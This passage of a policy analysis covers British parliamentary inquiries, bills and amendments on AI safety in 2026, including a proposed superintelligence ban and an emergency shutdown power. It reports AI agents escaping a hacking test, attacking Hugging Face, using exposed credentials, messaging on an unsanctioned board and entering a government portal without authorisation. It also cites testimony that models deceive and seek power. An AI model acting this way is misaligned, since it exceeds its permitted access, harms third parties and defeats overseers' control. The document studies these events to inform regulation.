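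Lord Dholakia asked each witness for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a threat to national security, ban its development in Britain and seek bans abroad. Research could resume if someone found a way to control such a system indefinitely. He had earlier suggested using training data to distinguish dangerous research from safe research, because a general system needs data of every kind while a biology tool might need only DNA data. He admitted that this would at best delay the problem. A rule based on data alone would also cover ordinary chatbots, which are already trained on very diverse text.

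Mollick asked for a fast-moving public body that stays close to the frontier of AI, and for public investment in a few useful areas such as AI tutors. To show how quickly evidence goes out of date, he described an OpenAI study in which experts compared AI's work with that of experienced professionals, without knowing which was which. The tasks had taken the professionals four to eight hours or more on average. In the summer of 2025, the experts preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time. By December, Mollick said, experts preferred a newer model's work more than 70% of the time.

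The next hearing, on 14 January 2026, was about remedies. Iulian Serban of LawZero told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that leading models were "brittle black boxes" whose behaviour their makers could not predict. He said researchers had seen them deceive people and seek power. LawZero, a non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer systems, was developing a guardrail to run on top of other companies' models, so Serban had some interest in persuading members that those models were inadequate. James Drayson, who runs the British company Locai Labs, called testing before release "the Wild West", because each company chose its own tests.

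Baroness Kennedy asked whether the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products run, should have specific obligations to avoid risks to human rights. All three witnesses said they should. Drayson was speaking partly against his own interest, although his company builds on open-source models whose developers would share the burden. The third witness, the consultant Kay Firth-Butterfield, wanted people always to know when they were dealing with AI, because otherwise they could not seek a remedy.

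The committee then questioned Google, Meta, Microsoft and three regulators. One regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not share the desire for new law. According to Mondaq, it said AI posed complex challenges to privacy but did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation". The last witness, on 25 February, was the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He said that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI only if people adopted it with trust, according to UK Parliament.

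### The escapes and resignations of summer 2026

The committee had already heard its last witness when OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's review later found that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into other services. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the models mistakenly had internet access because Anthropic and the partner running the tests had misunderstood each other, not because the models had deliberately broken out.

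OpenAI's barrier had failed, and Anthropic's had not been properly in place. A rule against agents escaping would address only the first problem, while a rule requiring companies to prove that their test environments are secure could address both. In each case the damage happened during the company's own testing, so laws that apply only when a company releases a model or a customer uses it would have applied too late.

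More cases emerged in September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal without authorisation in June.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded first, by letter. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what rules required companies to report such events and how confident the government was in developers' testing. She also questioned voluntary commitments. The committee noted that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

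Onwurah used the same letter to question the government's closeness to the companies. Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

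Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that the race towards self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives" (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Within days Parliament had invited him to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*). The incidents had shown that containment could fail, and Coxon added an insider's opinion that the companies would not fix the problem by themselves. His opinion is harder to check than the incidents but bears more directly on whether voluntary commitments are enough.

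### What the human rights committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* explains that the committee used the OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The committee's main criticism of British law was that it mostly applies to AI at the point of deployment, which makes the organisation using a system responsible for harm, rather than the developer. An employer might have to answer for a biased recruitment tool, for example, without being able to examine how the developer trained it.

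The committee therefore proposed an AI bill with duties at every stage from design to use. Companies would have to look for risks to human rights and prevent unacceptable ones. Their duties would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harm would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Organisations would have to tell people when AI significantly affected them, as Firth-Butterfield had suggested. Having a person nominally involved would not satisfy the rules on automated decisions.

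Some practices would be illegal, with the details to be set after a public consultation. Mondaq's summary lists subliminal techniques, emotional inference and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data. It also lists the development of very powerful AI, such as human-level general AI or superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control.

This proposal is close to what Yampolskiy had asked for, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights gave it little prominence. Its press release listed subliminal techniques and biometric data as possible subjects for a ban and did not mention superintelligence. A developer cannot observe whether a system evades control until the system exists, so a ban on developing one has to rely on some earlier sign. The witnesses had not agreed on what that sign would be, and the proposal leaves this hard question to the consultation.

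The transcripts suggest that the committee's proposal to ban superintelligence came from Yampolskiy, who made it at a public session nine months before the committee reported. Lord Alton chaired that session, and Alex Sobel, who chaired the committee when it reported, did not attend. Sobel had introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence six days before the report, so a critic could reasonably ask whether the committee had adopted his campaign, but he could not have adopted the report by himself.

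The committee wanted a single independent oversight body to enforce the law. The body would test systems and, if it found unacceptable risks, block a launch or order a product off the market. It would also publish binding codes of practice for companies, and could order a remedy for an individual who could not afford to go to court. AISI would gain a statutory footing, and developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to it for testing, which would remove the weakness that the launch of Mythos 5.1 had exposed two weeks earlier.

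Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, argued in *AI & Human Rights* that a central regulator might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and that an Act would take too long to deal with immediate risks. The first objection is strong for a diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator can judge better. It is weaker for a general-purpose model used by both hospitals and law firms, because no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

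### The hearing of 13 October

In September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to an urgent hearing. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers showed British policy and international agreements were "not yet fit for the future". According to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, MPs wanted to know whether the companies would accept compulsory independent testing before release. They also planned to ask about compulsory reporting of serious incidents, such as AI deceiving people or escaping human control.

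The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels at hourly intervals, none of which included Coxon. The first panel was made up of two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, and the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. The second was the four companies, and the third was AISI and senior officials. This order let MPs put the critics' evidence straight to the companies and then question the government about both.

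Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". He had left OpenAI because he stopped believing that it would act responsibly in building superintelligence. He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling the technology dangerous, but conceded that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024 (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Both men gave first-hand accounts of pressure on staff, though some of what they described was old by then. Kokotajlo's statement about the whole industry was a judgement, which MPs had to weigh against the companies' account.

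Tom Duff Gordon, speaking for OpenAI, told MPs that the company had recently cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment". He took this as proof that OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts on bad test results even when doing so hurts the company. But OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and no British law would have stopped it from releasing the model.

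Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, said the company considered its released models safe but was learning a lot about how people used them. He saw hacking as the most immediate risk, with Mythos finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. He also thought AI might cause real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons.

The companies also said what they would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would treat the warning as a top priority and could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. Both added that a developer can't always switch off a model that runs on another firm's infrastructure, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli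 AI*. Under Anthropic's promise, the company itself would decide whether the evidence was convincing.

Officials from AISI, the Cabinet Office and the business department were the last to give evidence. The next day Byrne said they had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act. He also complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed. His comments appeared in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), which announced that the committee would keep investigating AI safety long term.

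### Ten gaps in Britain's safeguards

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, finished its first report four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* presents safety as good for the economy. Using OECD estimates, the committee calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. The £400 billion figure does not measure how much of that growth depends on a safety law.

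The report lists ten gaps, from the first decisions about a model to compensation after it has done harm. The committee started with the lack of any official definition of unacceptable harm. Companies set their own safety thresholds, so a promise not to release unsafe models could mean something different at each company.

The next two gaps concern evidence. No law gives the state access to models or requires independent verification of developers' safety claims. Outside evaluators told the committee that they had no guaranteed access. The committee proposed requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims and let evaluators examine the systems properly.

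The fourth gap, which the July incidents exposed most clearly, is that Britain has few controls on how a company trains, tests, contains or internally uses a model before release. The committee wanted the new safeguards to apply during development, and a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing. The fifth gap is the lack of a required safety assessment for high-risk systems. The committee wanted companies to produce one, with independent scrutiny, before deploying such a system, and to repeat it if the system's abilities, safeguards or use changed materially. Companies update models after release, so the results of a single test at launch could soon be out of date.

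Sixth, no law requires companies to report incidents and near misses. Anthropic's experience in July is a good argument for one. It found its own failures only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and companies don't get that warning when others keep their failures private.

The power to stop a model and the danger of irreversible release are linked, though the report treats them as separate gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would respond to a warning, but each would have decided how. The committee wanted a regulator with legal powers to delay or prohibit deployment and to suspend services whose risks nobody could control. Such powers are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy the model and run it privately. The regulator has to act before publication, and Britain can do this only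 for developers within its reach. The committee noted that Chinese developers were releasing more and more open-weight models.

The ninth gap is in liability and redress. If one company makes a model, a second hosts it and a third sells the product, a person harmed by the model may not know whom to sue. The committee asked ministers to clarify who is responsible along this chain.

The last gap is whistleblower protection, where the committee relied heavily on the former employees. They had described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that could keep staff quiet, according to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law. The committee asked for protected channels for staff to report concerns. A regulator would need these channels for its other work too, because an inspector who sees only what a company hands over may never learn of a forecast or a failed test.

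### Five approaches to regulation

The committee suggested that Britain might need five kinds of law together, since it did not think any single kind would close all ten gaps. It asked the government to explain how existing and new legislation would fit into those five kinds.

Targeted rules would deal with known risks, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents. A general duty on developers to prevent harm could cover dangers that nobody had yet listed. British health and safety law similarly requires employers to protect workers even from hazards that no regulation names. But under such a duty, a developer may not know how much prevention is enough until a regulator or a court decides.

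A framework of digital rights would overlap with the human rights committee's work by giving people protections and remedies. Remedies suit a wrong decision about a loan or a job, but nobody can adequately compensate people for a catastrophe. Criminal offences would punish people who misuse AI and those who help them, but would have done little about the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody had instructed the agents to attack the company.

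Finally, an international convention could bind developers that British law does not reach. Most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China. The committee wanted ministers to publish their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months, but it insisted that talks abroad must not delay safeguards at home. Officials had testified that the government had not decided how to act domestically, so a treaty that might take years would have given the government a reason to put off that decision.

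### Who would decide how much risk is acceptable

Under the committee's plan, AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would set the limits, and a separate regulator would enforce them. Suppose AISI found that a new model gave useful help in one in fifty attempts to plan a biological attack. It would report that figure, how it had tested the model and how uncertain the result was. Ministers would already have set a limit on such help, which they would have to defend in Parliament. If the result exceeded the limit, the regulator could delay the launch until the developer had fixed the problem.

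The evidence to the two committees suggests that AISI could not do all three jobs, because AI safety is not a purely technical matter. The leading companies all employ skilled researchers but set different thresholds, and a better test would not settle which threshold was right. Kokotajlo complained about the industry's tolerance for risk. How much risk to tolerate is a choice about what other people should have to endure, and his former colleagues' technical skill gave them no special authority to make it.

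Keeping the jobs apart also has practical advantages. AISI's researchers could report an awkward result without having to decide whether to stop a profitable product. They could also keep working with developers on safeguards while another body imposed penalties. The regulator could not quietly relax a limit that ministers had set in public. The committee also wanted companies, the public and Parliament to know what evidence each limit relied on and how to challenge it.

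The human rights committee would instead let an oversight body test a system, decide that the risk was unacceptable and block the launch, so ministers would not make decisions about individual systems. Ministers might set loose limits on AI because they are also trying to attract AI companies to Britain. But an independent body that set the limits itself would be harder for voters to hold to account. The business committee's plan leaves the limits to ministers, whom Parliament can question and voters can remove.

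Ministers would still depend on AISI to tell them which limits were measurable. AISI can count successful jailbreaks, but no accepted test shows whether a future system would escape control, so ministers would sometimes have to set a limit without a reliable way to tell whether a system exceeded it. They could then require the developer to prove that its system was safe, as the committee's demand for evidence before release implies.

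### Recommendations without the power to enforce them

Neither committee can pass a law, fine a company, examine a model or force a witness to travel from abroad. Byrne's committee had invited leaders of the four companies, but none sent its chief executive. MPs heard that OpenAI had cancelled a model over failed tests, but they could not rerun the tests.

The government's first response to the human rights committee did not promise a law. A spokesperson said that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace and that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. This did not address the committee's request for AISI to have legal powers. Commenting on the report, Sobel accused the government of lacking urgency. In TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he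 said that waiting to see what happened in such a fast-moving industry meant noticing the growing risks too late. The government had made no commitments by 14 November, the deadline for its formal reply.

By convention, the government has until about the middle of January 2027 to answer the business committee, which wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, but this was not a reply to the ten gaps the committee had identified. The committee has kept its inquiry open to track what ministers and companies promise and to call them back if they do not deliver. It has also begun collecting evidence on a global convention for AI safety.

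## What the British bills and amendments would do

Both committees asked ministers to write an AI law, but a few legislators had already written parts of one. Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain. Sobel and Lord Clement-Jones also proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the government's security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Their amendments would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. Lord Holmes had earlier proposed a law covering AI in every sector. By early December 2026 none of these proposals had become law.

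### The ban and its penalties

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. He told MPs that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI had drafted the text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full draft has 42 clauses and defines superintelligence in almost the same words as Sobel's bill, though other details may have changed before September.

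Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not mention intelligence, so a system could qualify without being better than people at most things.

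Clause 7 would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing a superintelligent system, or to work with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. A company accused of the intentional offence could not use the benefits of its research or its voluntary safety commitments, like those made in Seoul, as a defence. Clause 9 would prohibit deploying or operating a superintelligent system.

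An individual could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and add a daily fine if the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model, the training data and the hardware involved, and destroy whatever investigators did not need as evidence.

Anyone who took part in a company's offence, including employees, would also be guilty unless they could show that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who had suspected what a project was for would struggle to meet all three conditions. The bill would protect staff who reported an offence in good faith.

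### Precursors and enforcement

The bill also covers "precursors", things that bring superintelligence closer, because a ban on finished systems would come too late if nobody could control one. It divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants.

The main resource is computing power. The home secretary would designate large suppliers, and each would have to keep a register of its customers, recording how much capacity they used and, if known, what for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

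The draft lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the skills, for example by filtering training data and by not rewarding the behaviour during training. The home secretary would set the precautions by regulation, explain to Parliament which dangers they addressed, and review that explanation at least every six months. (In the draft, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, a slip that MPs would normally correct in committee.)

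Automated AI research is the only accelerant named in the draft. It would be illegal to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and shape its aims or methods without a person approving these before each important stage. The maximum penalty would again be life imprisonment. A laboratory could still use AI to write code under such supervision. The clause deals with recursive self-improvement, and ControlAI wrote it months before Andy Burnham warned MPs about the same danger.

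The home secretary could enforce the law in several ways, or delegate the work to a public authority.

| Power | When the home secretary could use it | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The company has duties under the law, or there are grounds to suspect illegal development | Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems |
| Suspension notice | A company has probably broken the law or is likely to, and its work could contribute to superintelligence | Stopping an activity, or the use of particular systems, for a set period |
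| Preservation notice | Data or equipment may be relevant to an investigation | Preventing anyone from deleting or altering it |
| Emergency direction | A system's precursor skill is at or near a level that threatens national security | Stopping or restricting work for up to six months at a time, even if nobody has broken the law |

Unlike AISI, inspectors would have the power to run tests without letting the developer watch or keep the results, so the developer could not adjust its next model to pass the same tests.

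The offences would apply only to activities in Britain, but a project would count as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place there. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might therefore break the law with a model it designed there and trained in an American data centre. The offences would not cover an American company that did all its work in the United States.

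For that reason the bill would also require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban. Britain would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on superintelligence in each half of the year, and the home secretary would report to Parliament annually on progress. The government would have to prepare in case someone built a superintelligence anyway, and rehearse its plans every six months. A court could check whether the meetings and rehearsals had taken place, but no British law can make other governments agree to a ban.

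### Testing the definition on one model

A court deciding whether to send someone to prison needs a more settled definition of superintelligence than ministers do.

Suppose a company in London trains a general-purpose model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes 90 days. On day 45, tests show that the model can break into a well-defended corporate network without help, which the company's previous model could not do. People are still better than the model at some things, such as managing a year-long project.

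A definition based on computation is the easiest to apply. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token, so the London model needs about 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁵, operations. The American ban bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The London model would pass that threshold a sixth of the way through training, on day 15. The company would know this before training started, and a regulator could prove it from records of the chips and hours used.

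However, computation is only a rough guide to danger. A company with better methods might produce the same hacking ability with a tenth of the computation, while a very large model trained only on weather data might be harmless. Someone therefore has to keep the threshold up to date. The American bill would let a government secretary adjust it every year. California's legislators were more cautious about delegating this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed the attorney general's power to change which developers their frontier AI law covered and asked for annual recommendations instead.

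Defining superintelligence by capability is closer to what most people mean by the word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades, describes it as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The London model would not qualify, because people still manage long projects better. It might qualify if the definition only required surpassing people in most fields. Prosecutors would then have to establish in court which fields counted, and whether to compare the model with an average person or the best in the world. They also could not test for the abilities until the model had them.

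Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its effects. A model that could break into a company's network would not qualify on that basis alone, because a company is not one of the authorities the bill lists. It might qualify if an expert witness said it could also disable the police's radio network. Clause 3 does not require a system to act by itself, so the definition might cover a model that did this only on a hostile state's orders, which most people would call a hacking tool.

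The wording ControlAI used for the shutdown amendment in the spring would exclude such a tool. That wording, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, described superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The same MP and campaign group thus proposed two legal definitions in one year, and the London model could fall under only one of them.

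Defining superintelligence by effect would stop a developer from escaping the law by finding one task at which people still do better. But in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and experts would probably disagree about what a model could do to an army it had never attacked.

The clauses on precursors would make a prosecution much easier. If the company had set out to train a model that could break into networks unaided, perhaps so that banks could test their defences, it would have committed the development offence as soon as that work began, whether or not the finished model met the definition of superintelligence.

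If the company had only wanted a better general-purpose model, the result on day 45 would matter because a court would presume that a material improvement in hacking had created a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company had failed to consider the risk properly, or had carried on when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Ignoring the required precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness.

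The company could therefore be convicted of reckless development without proof that its model was superintelligent. Convicting it of releasing the model would be harder, because Clause 9 contains no such presumption and applies only to a system that actually meets the definition.

This makes the ban much broader than the bill's title suggests. Training a model to program better also tends to make it better at hacking. Given how quickly hacking ability has risen in AISI's tests, nearly every new frontier model would probably show a material improvement in at least one listed skill. How much frontier development could continue in Britain would then depend on which precautions ministers chose and what a court thought a reasonable developer would do, neither of which companies would know when the law took effect.

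The company might also be tempted to skip the test on day 45, because a bad result could be used as evidence against it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring courts to consider how foreseeable the risk was and by providing for some protection for companies that report accidents. But the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, while ministers would have six months to set up the reporting scheme.

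A workable law would probably need to combine all three approaches. Computing power could determine which companies had to notify a regulator before training, and tests of specific abilities could determine when they had to stop. The effect on national security could justify the ban without prosecutors having to prove that effect. The draft goes some way towards this by monitoring computing power and listing abilities, but it sets no numerical limit for either and leaves any thresholds to ministers.

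### The second reading

MPs normally first debate the principle of a bill at its second reading. The second reading of Sobel's bill was set for Friday 13 November. Bills low on a Friday's list rarely get a debate. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records members calling "Object" to block one such bill after another, including bills on ticket sales and peat.

Coverage of Sobel's bill gives no result for 13 November, so it is unclear whether MPs debated it, objected to it or put it off. The bill had not become law by early December, and the government had not withdrawn its opposition.

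The bill could still be taken up on another Friday before the parliamentary session ends, when unfinished private members' bills lapse. The session may run for some time, since Mondaq does not expect the next one to open before late 2027. The bill would also need a money resolution from a minister.

On the day the proposed ban was introduced, the government refused to support it but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

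### How the shutdown power would work

Sobel's earlier amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have given ministers a more limited power. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes it as an emergency measure for when an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Ministers could then have ordered a data centre in Britain to shut down or switch off a particular AI system. The power would have applied whether a hostile state was misusing the system or the system had escaped human control.

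Before any emergency, data centres would have had to install equipment for carrying out a shutdown order and practise using it in regular drills. A large data centre may run hospital records and online shops alongside the dangerous system, so its staff would need to know how to shut that system down without stopping the others. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to deal with the cause and set up monitoring before restarting.

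Ministers would have to give an operator as much notice of a shutdown as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. Those safeguards protect a company against a minister who panics or acts on poor evidence. But if the system kept running while the court considered the case, an automated attack might be over before the court ruled, which could defeat the purpose of the power. A sensible arrangement would let ministers shut the system down at once and have a court review the order soon afterwards.

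The 11 MPs behind the amendment included John McDonnell and Dawn Butler from Labour and two Conservatives, Sir Desmond Swayne and the former science minister George Freeman. The government did not endorse it, and the Commons did not add it to the bill. In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Sobel urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. He also admitted in PoliticsHome that the power was "not without its limits", and argued that Parliament would still have to deal with superintelligence itself.

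Clement-Jones proposed his version in the Lords. According to TechRadar, he called it a last resort and a "vital safety net" that would let an accountable minister stop a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure. It would also have allowed ministers to close premises, according to Mondaq (2026).

### Why the government refused

The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access at home would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing AI. Both statements are true, but they do not fully answer the amendment, which would have let ministers stop a particular system or data centre rather than AI in general. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti had defended it for cases where attackers were using British data centres or a company was building superintelligence in Britain.

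A more serious problem is that most frontier models run in data centres abroad, where a British minister cannot order anyone to switch them off. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, pointed out that Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. Ministers might cut British users off from a foreign model, but its operators could still attack British networks. Cutting it off could also weaken Britain's defences, because British companies use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Smith's example was a flaw that someone had just found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language that experts think runs on 70% of websites. As a remedy, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) proposes that British firms rely less on foreign technology.

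A shutdown power is also useless until someone notices that something is wrong. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before the Hugging Face attack without anyone noticing, and around 700 took part in the attack. No one would have had reason to order a shutdown during those days, so requiring companies to monitor their agents and report incidents would have been more useful.

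In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot made a related objection: a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He wanted companies instead to know which passwords and networks each agent can use, and to be able to withdraw its access. That is good advice for most incidents, but Clement-Jones's power was for the rare case in which a company had failed to do this and lives or power stations were at risk. Even an imperfect power might then be worth having, provided the system was in Britain.

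By November the amendment was dead.

### What the government added to the bill

The government used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to respond to the summer's incidents. On 12 October it said it would consider strengthening the bill against AI risks to hospitals and utilities, and look at how to collect reports of near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, leaving the details to be set in regulations after it consulted industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

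Commentators disagreed about how far the new clause would go. Smith thought it gave ministers very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. The clause could cover a foreign developer whose only connection with Britain was that a British energy company used its model. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have little time to examine it.

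In *Cyber security*, an opinion article published after MPs had debated the clause, Miller argued that it was too weak. He wrote that ministers could gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies would report near misses only if they chose to. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

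Both accounts may be right, since a power can reach far geographically and still apply only after something has gone wrong. If the minister could not immediately think of an example, companies will struggle to prepare for the clause, and much will depend on the regulations. Either way, the clause has a different purpose from the shutdown amendment, which was meant to stop an incident in progress.

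Peers proposed other changes to the same bill. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the current division of work between regulators. The government rejected the single regulator. The bill was still not law on 1 December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming.

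### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes first introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It was much less concerned with catastrophe than Sobel's. It would have set up an AI Authority to check for gaps in how existing regulators covered AI, and it would have put general principles such as safety, transparency and fairness into law. Businesses using AI would have needed an officer responsible for it, and developers would have had to account for the data and copyrighted work they trained on.

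The Lords passed that version in 2024, but it fell when the general election ended the parliament. Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after that first reading, and the session ended in the spring of 2026.

Holmes has since turned to amendments, proposing 48 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He also supported Birt's regulator, which resembled his own earlier plan. An AI Authority on his model could have found that nobody was responsible for frontier models, but it would have had no power to stop one.

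### The letter of 11 September and the uses of a failed bill

Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers sent Burnham their letter in support of it. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the Conservative Lord Goldsmith. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

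Burnham's November plan for the G20 met part of that request. He hoped for an agreement he called the "Manchester Compact", and set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But his plan did not include the ban on superintelligence that the letter's signatories had wanted in a treaty. The letter may have influenced his decision to include the G20 in his plans, but AISI's warning and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions were more immediate reasons for him to act.

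Sobel's bill drew attention to the subject and made ministers, who had spent months declining to speculate about legislation, say on 8 September whether they supported a specific text. After Sobel introduced it, another Labour MP, Darren Jones, wrote to Burnham and the OECD calling for the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence. The human rights committee recommended a similar ban within a week, and American legislators introduced their own bill before the end of the month, although both had already been preparing their proposals.

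It is harder to show that the bill changed the law. The government's October amendment came six weeks later, but Miller says it was widely seen as a response to the Hugging Face attack. The bill may even have made it easier for ministers to refuse, because a ban that could stop most frontier training in Britain is simpler to reject than a duty to report incidents.

Sobel's bill seems unlikely to pass, but its text may still be useful. If a later incident persuades ministers to legislate quickly, officials could borrow its draft clauses on computing suppliers, inspections and automated research, and they would have some warning of where the definitions fail. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, offers a precedent. The campaign's draft bill did not become law, but the government introduced its own, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. However, that campaign had far more support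 among MPs than Sobel's bill has.

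## Why British governments have held back from a law

Labour entered the 2024 general election promising an AI law. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). The pledge did not cover the many businesses that only use AI.

Within two weeks of winning the 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government softened its pledge to regulate AI. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out the laws a government intends to pass, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. They announced about 40 bills, but no AI bill.

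### Two years of postponement

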